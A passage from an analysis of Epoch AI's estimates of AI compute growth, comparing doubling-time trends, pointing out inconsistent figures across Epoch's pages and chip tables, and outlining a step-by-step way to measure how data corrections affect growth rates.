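Total capacity keeps growing faster than newly installed capacity for a few years, even though every figure is correct. In Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, total capacity likewise tripled while newly installed capacity grew 2.7×.

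The title *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* is misleading, however. Emberson writes there that Epoch AI fitted the seven-month trend to the amount of compute sold each quarter. Both trends therefore appear to measure sales, and they differ mainly in the period covered, since a trend starting in 2022 includes the surge of 2023 and one starting in 2024 does not.

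The rows of the chip table behind the seven-month figure add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a 5.9× increase that confirms the surge. However, the rows for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024, and they make up a quarter of the total for the first three months of that year. If Epoch AI fitted the trend to the table as it stands, some of the growth since 2022 comes from counting more manufacturers.

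Two other Epoch AI trends have the same doubling times but measure something else, so a doubling time quoted without its subject is ambiguous. The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months.

### Figures that disagree across Epoch AI's pages

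Some differences between pages don't reflect new evidence. In the December 2026 copy of its page on compute since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4× a year in the summary and 4.7× in the results table. A September 2025 copy of the main data page already had 4.4×, so Epoch AI may have updated the analysis without updating the summary. The 4.4× figure is within the table's interval, but a citation of the page is ambiguous unless it specifies which figure it uses.

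Other figures are out of date or hard to reconcile:

- The largest known data center has about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's main findings and 1.5 million on the November dashboard. They name different sites, so this is a new record holder or an old page rather than a correction.
- In the China analysis, Epoch AI reports 2,233 models with both a date and a compute figure in January 2025. The whole database had only 1,429 compute figures in November 2026, so the larger number probably counts something else.
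- The chip table still has a note saying that Amazon shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, although Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March 2026.
- Epoch AI's compute table gives DeepSeek-R1 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its base model 3.4 × 10²⁴. The difference matches Epoch AI's original estimate for R1's reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek's disclosure later contradicted. But the newest model in the table predates that disclosure by 12 days, so the table can't show whether Epoch AI has since corrected the record.

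### How often corrections have moved a headline number

There is no documented case of a correction changing the main growth rate of training compute. The published changes to the rate have other explanations, such as new models or a different time period. In the August 2026 comparison described earlier, a single new model caused the tiny change. But Epoch AI doesn't log changes to individual compute figures, so small effects from corrections could have gone unnoticed.

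The list of the largest training runs by year has changed more. AlphaGo Zero stopped being the largest run of 2017 when its figure fell, and another model replaced Megatron-Turing NLG as the largest of 2021. Only the AlphaGo Zero change clearly involves a change to an existing figure, and even that may reflect a new way of counting. The figure for Grok 4, the current record holder, was the same in March, September and December 2026.

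Documented corrections have changed chip estimates the most. Between January and April 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's chip capacity by 36 percent, cut its count of Trainium2 chips by 44 percent and removed a double count of about 5 percent from the total for all owners. The Trainium2 correction had a much smaller effect on the worldwide total. It removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or around 4 percent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026.

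Anyone with an old copy of the model database could measure the effect of corrections on the growth rate directly:

1. Fit the trend to the old copy, using the published period and definition.
2. Replace the old compute figures with the current ones for the same models, and fit it again. The difference is the effect of revisions.
3. Add the models and compute figures that Epoch AI has since filled in for the same period. The further difference is the effect of better coverage.
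4. Extend the period to the present, then apply any new definition, and note the change after each step.

For a frontier trend, the second step should initially keep the original list of models. Otherwise a revised figure could change which models are in the top 5 or top 10, and the result would mix the effect of the revised figures with the effect of the changed list.
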